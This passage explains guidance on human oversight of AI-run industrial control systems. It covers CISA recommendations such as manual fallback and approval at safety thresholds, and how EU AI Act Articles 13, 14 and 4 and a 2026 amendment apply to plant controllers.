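- keep a way to return any AI-run process to conventional automation or manual operation;
- limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved;
- agree with suppliers when AI features can be switched off, and leave that control with the plant;
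- add ways of bypassing or replacing the AI to their safety and incident procedures.

CISA urges particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. But requiring approval for every action would work poorly for a learned supervisory controller that makes a decision every three minutes, because operators would soon approve actions out of habit. For AI that changes control logic, CISA suggests human checks at safety thresholds or changes of state. A plant could apply the same idea by requiring approval only before the controller starts an engine.

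CISA says that owners need to know the conditions in which a system can fail and how often it raises false alarms. It advises operators to request clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions, and owners to explore interpretable models where possible. But CISA says it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control. Its detailed monitoring example is a maintenance predictor that can only read plant data, so engineers would have to adapt that advice for a controller that acts on the plant.

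### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems. As the EXPLAIN Project notes, Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed, must also supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limitations.

Under Article 14, which concerns human oversight, the people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret outputs, override them and interrupt the system, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, qualifies these duties with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". The article therefore calls for both a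 way to stop the system and enough understanding to know when to use it, but it probably does not require an explanation of every valve movement.

Many plant controllers may fall outside these duties. An industrial controller can count as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that is covered by listed EU product laws and needs a third-party safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be a safety component in critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

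The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that only lowers a heating bill is therefore probably not high-risk, but it may be if its failure could burst a tank.

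Safeguards could affect this classification. A company might argue that Articles 13 and 14 do not apply because its independent shutdown system prevents a controller failure from endangering anyone. Whether that argument would succeed is uncertain. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, draft guidelines from May 2026 limit the critical-infrastructure category to systems that directly protect physical integrity, and exclude those used for optimisation. But that draft predates the amendment, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

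The amendment also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the listed areas of use, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered through product law. Under the amendment, Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip, a French occupational-risk body, expects that manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

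Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A plant that retrains its controller after that date would have to determine whether the new control policy counts as a significant design change.

A weaker duty already covers AI systems outside the high-risk category. Under the amended Article 4, companies that provide or use AI must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it, but they do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.
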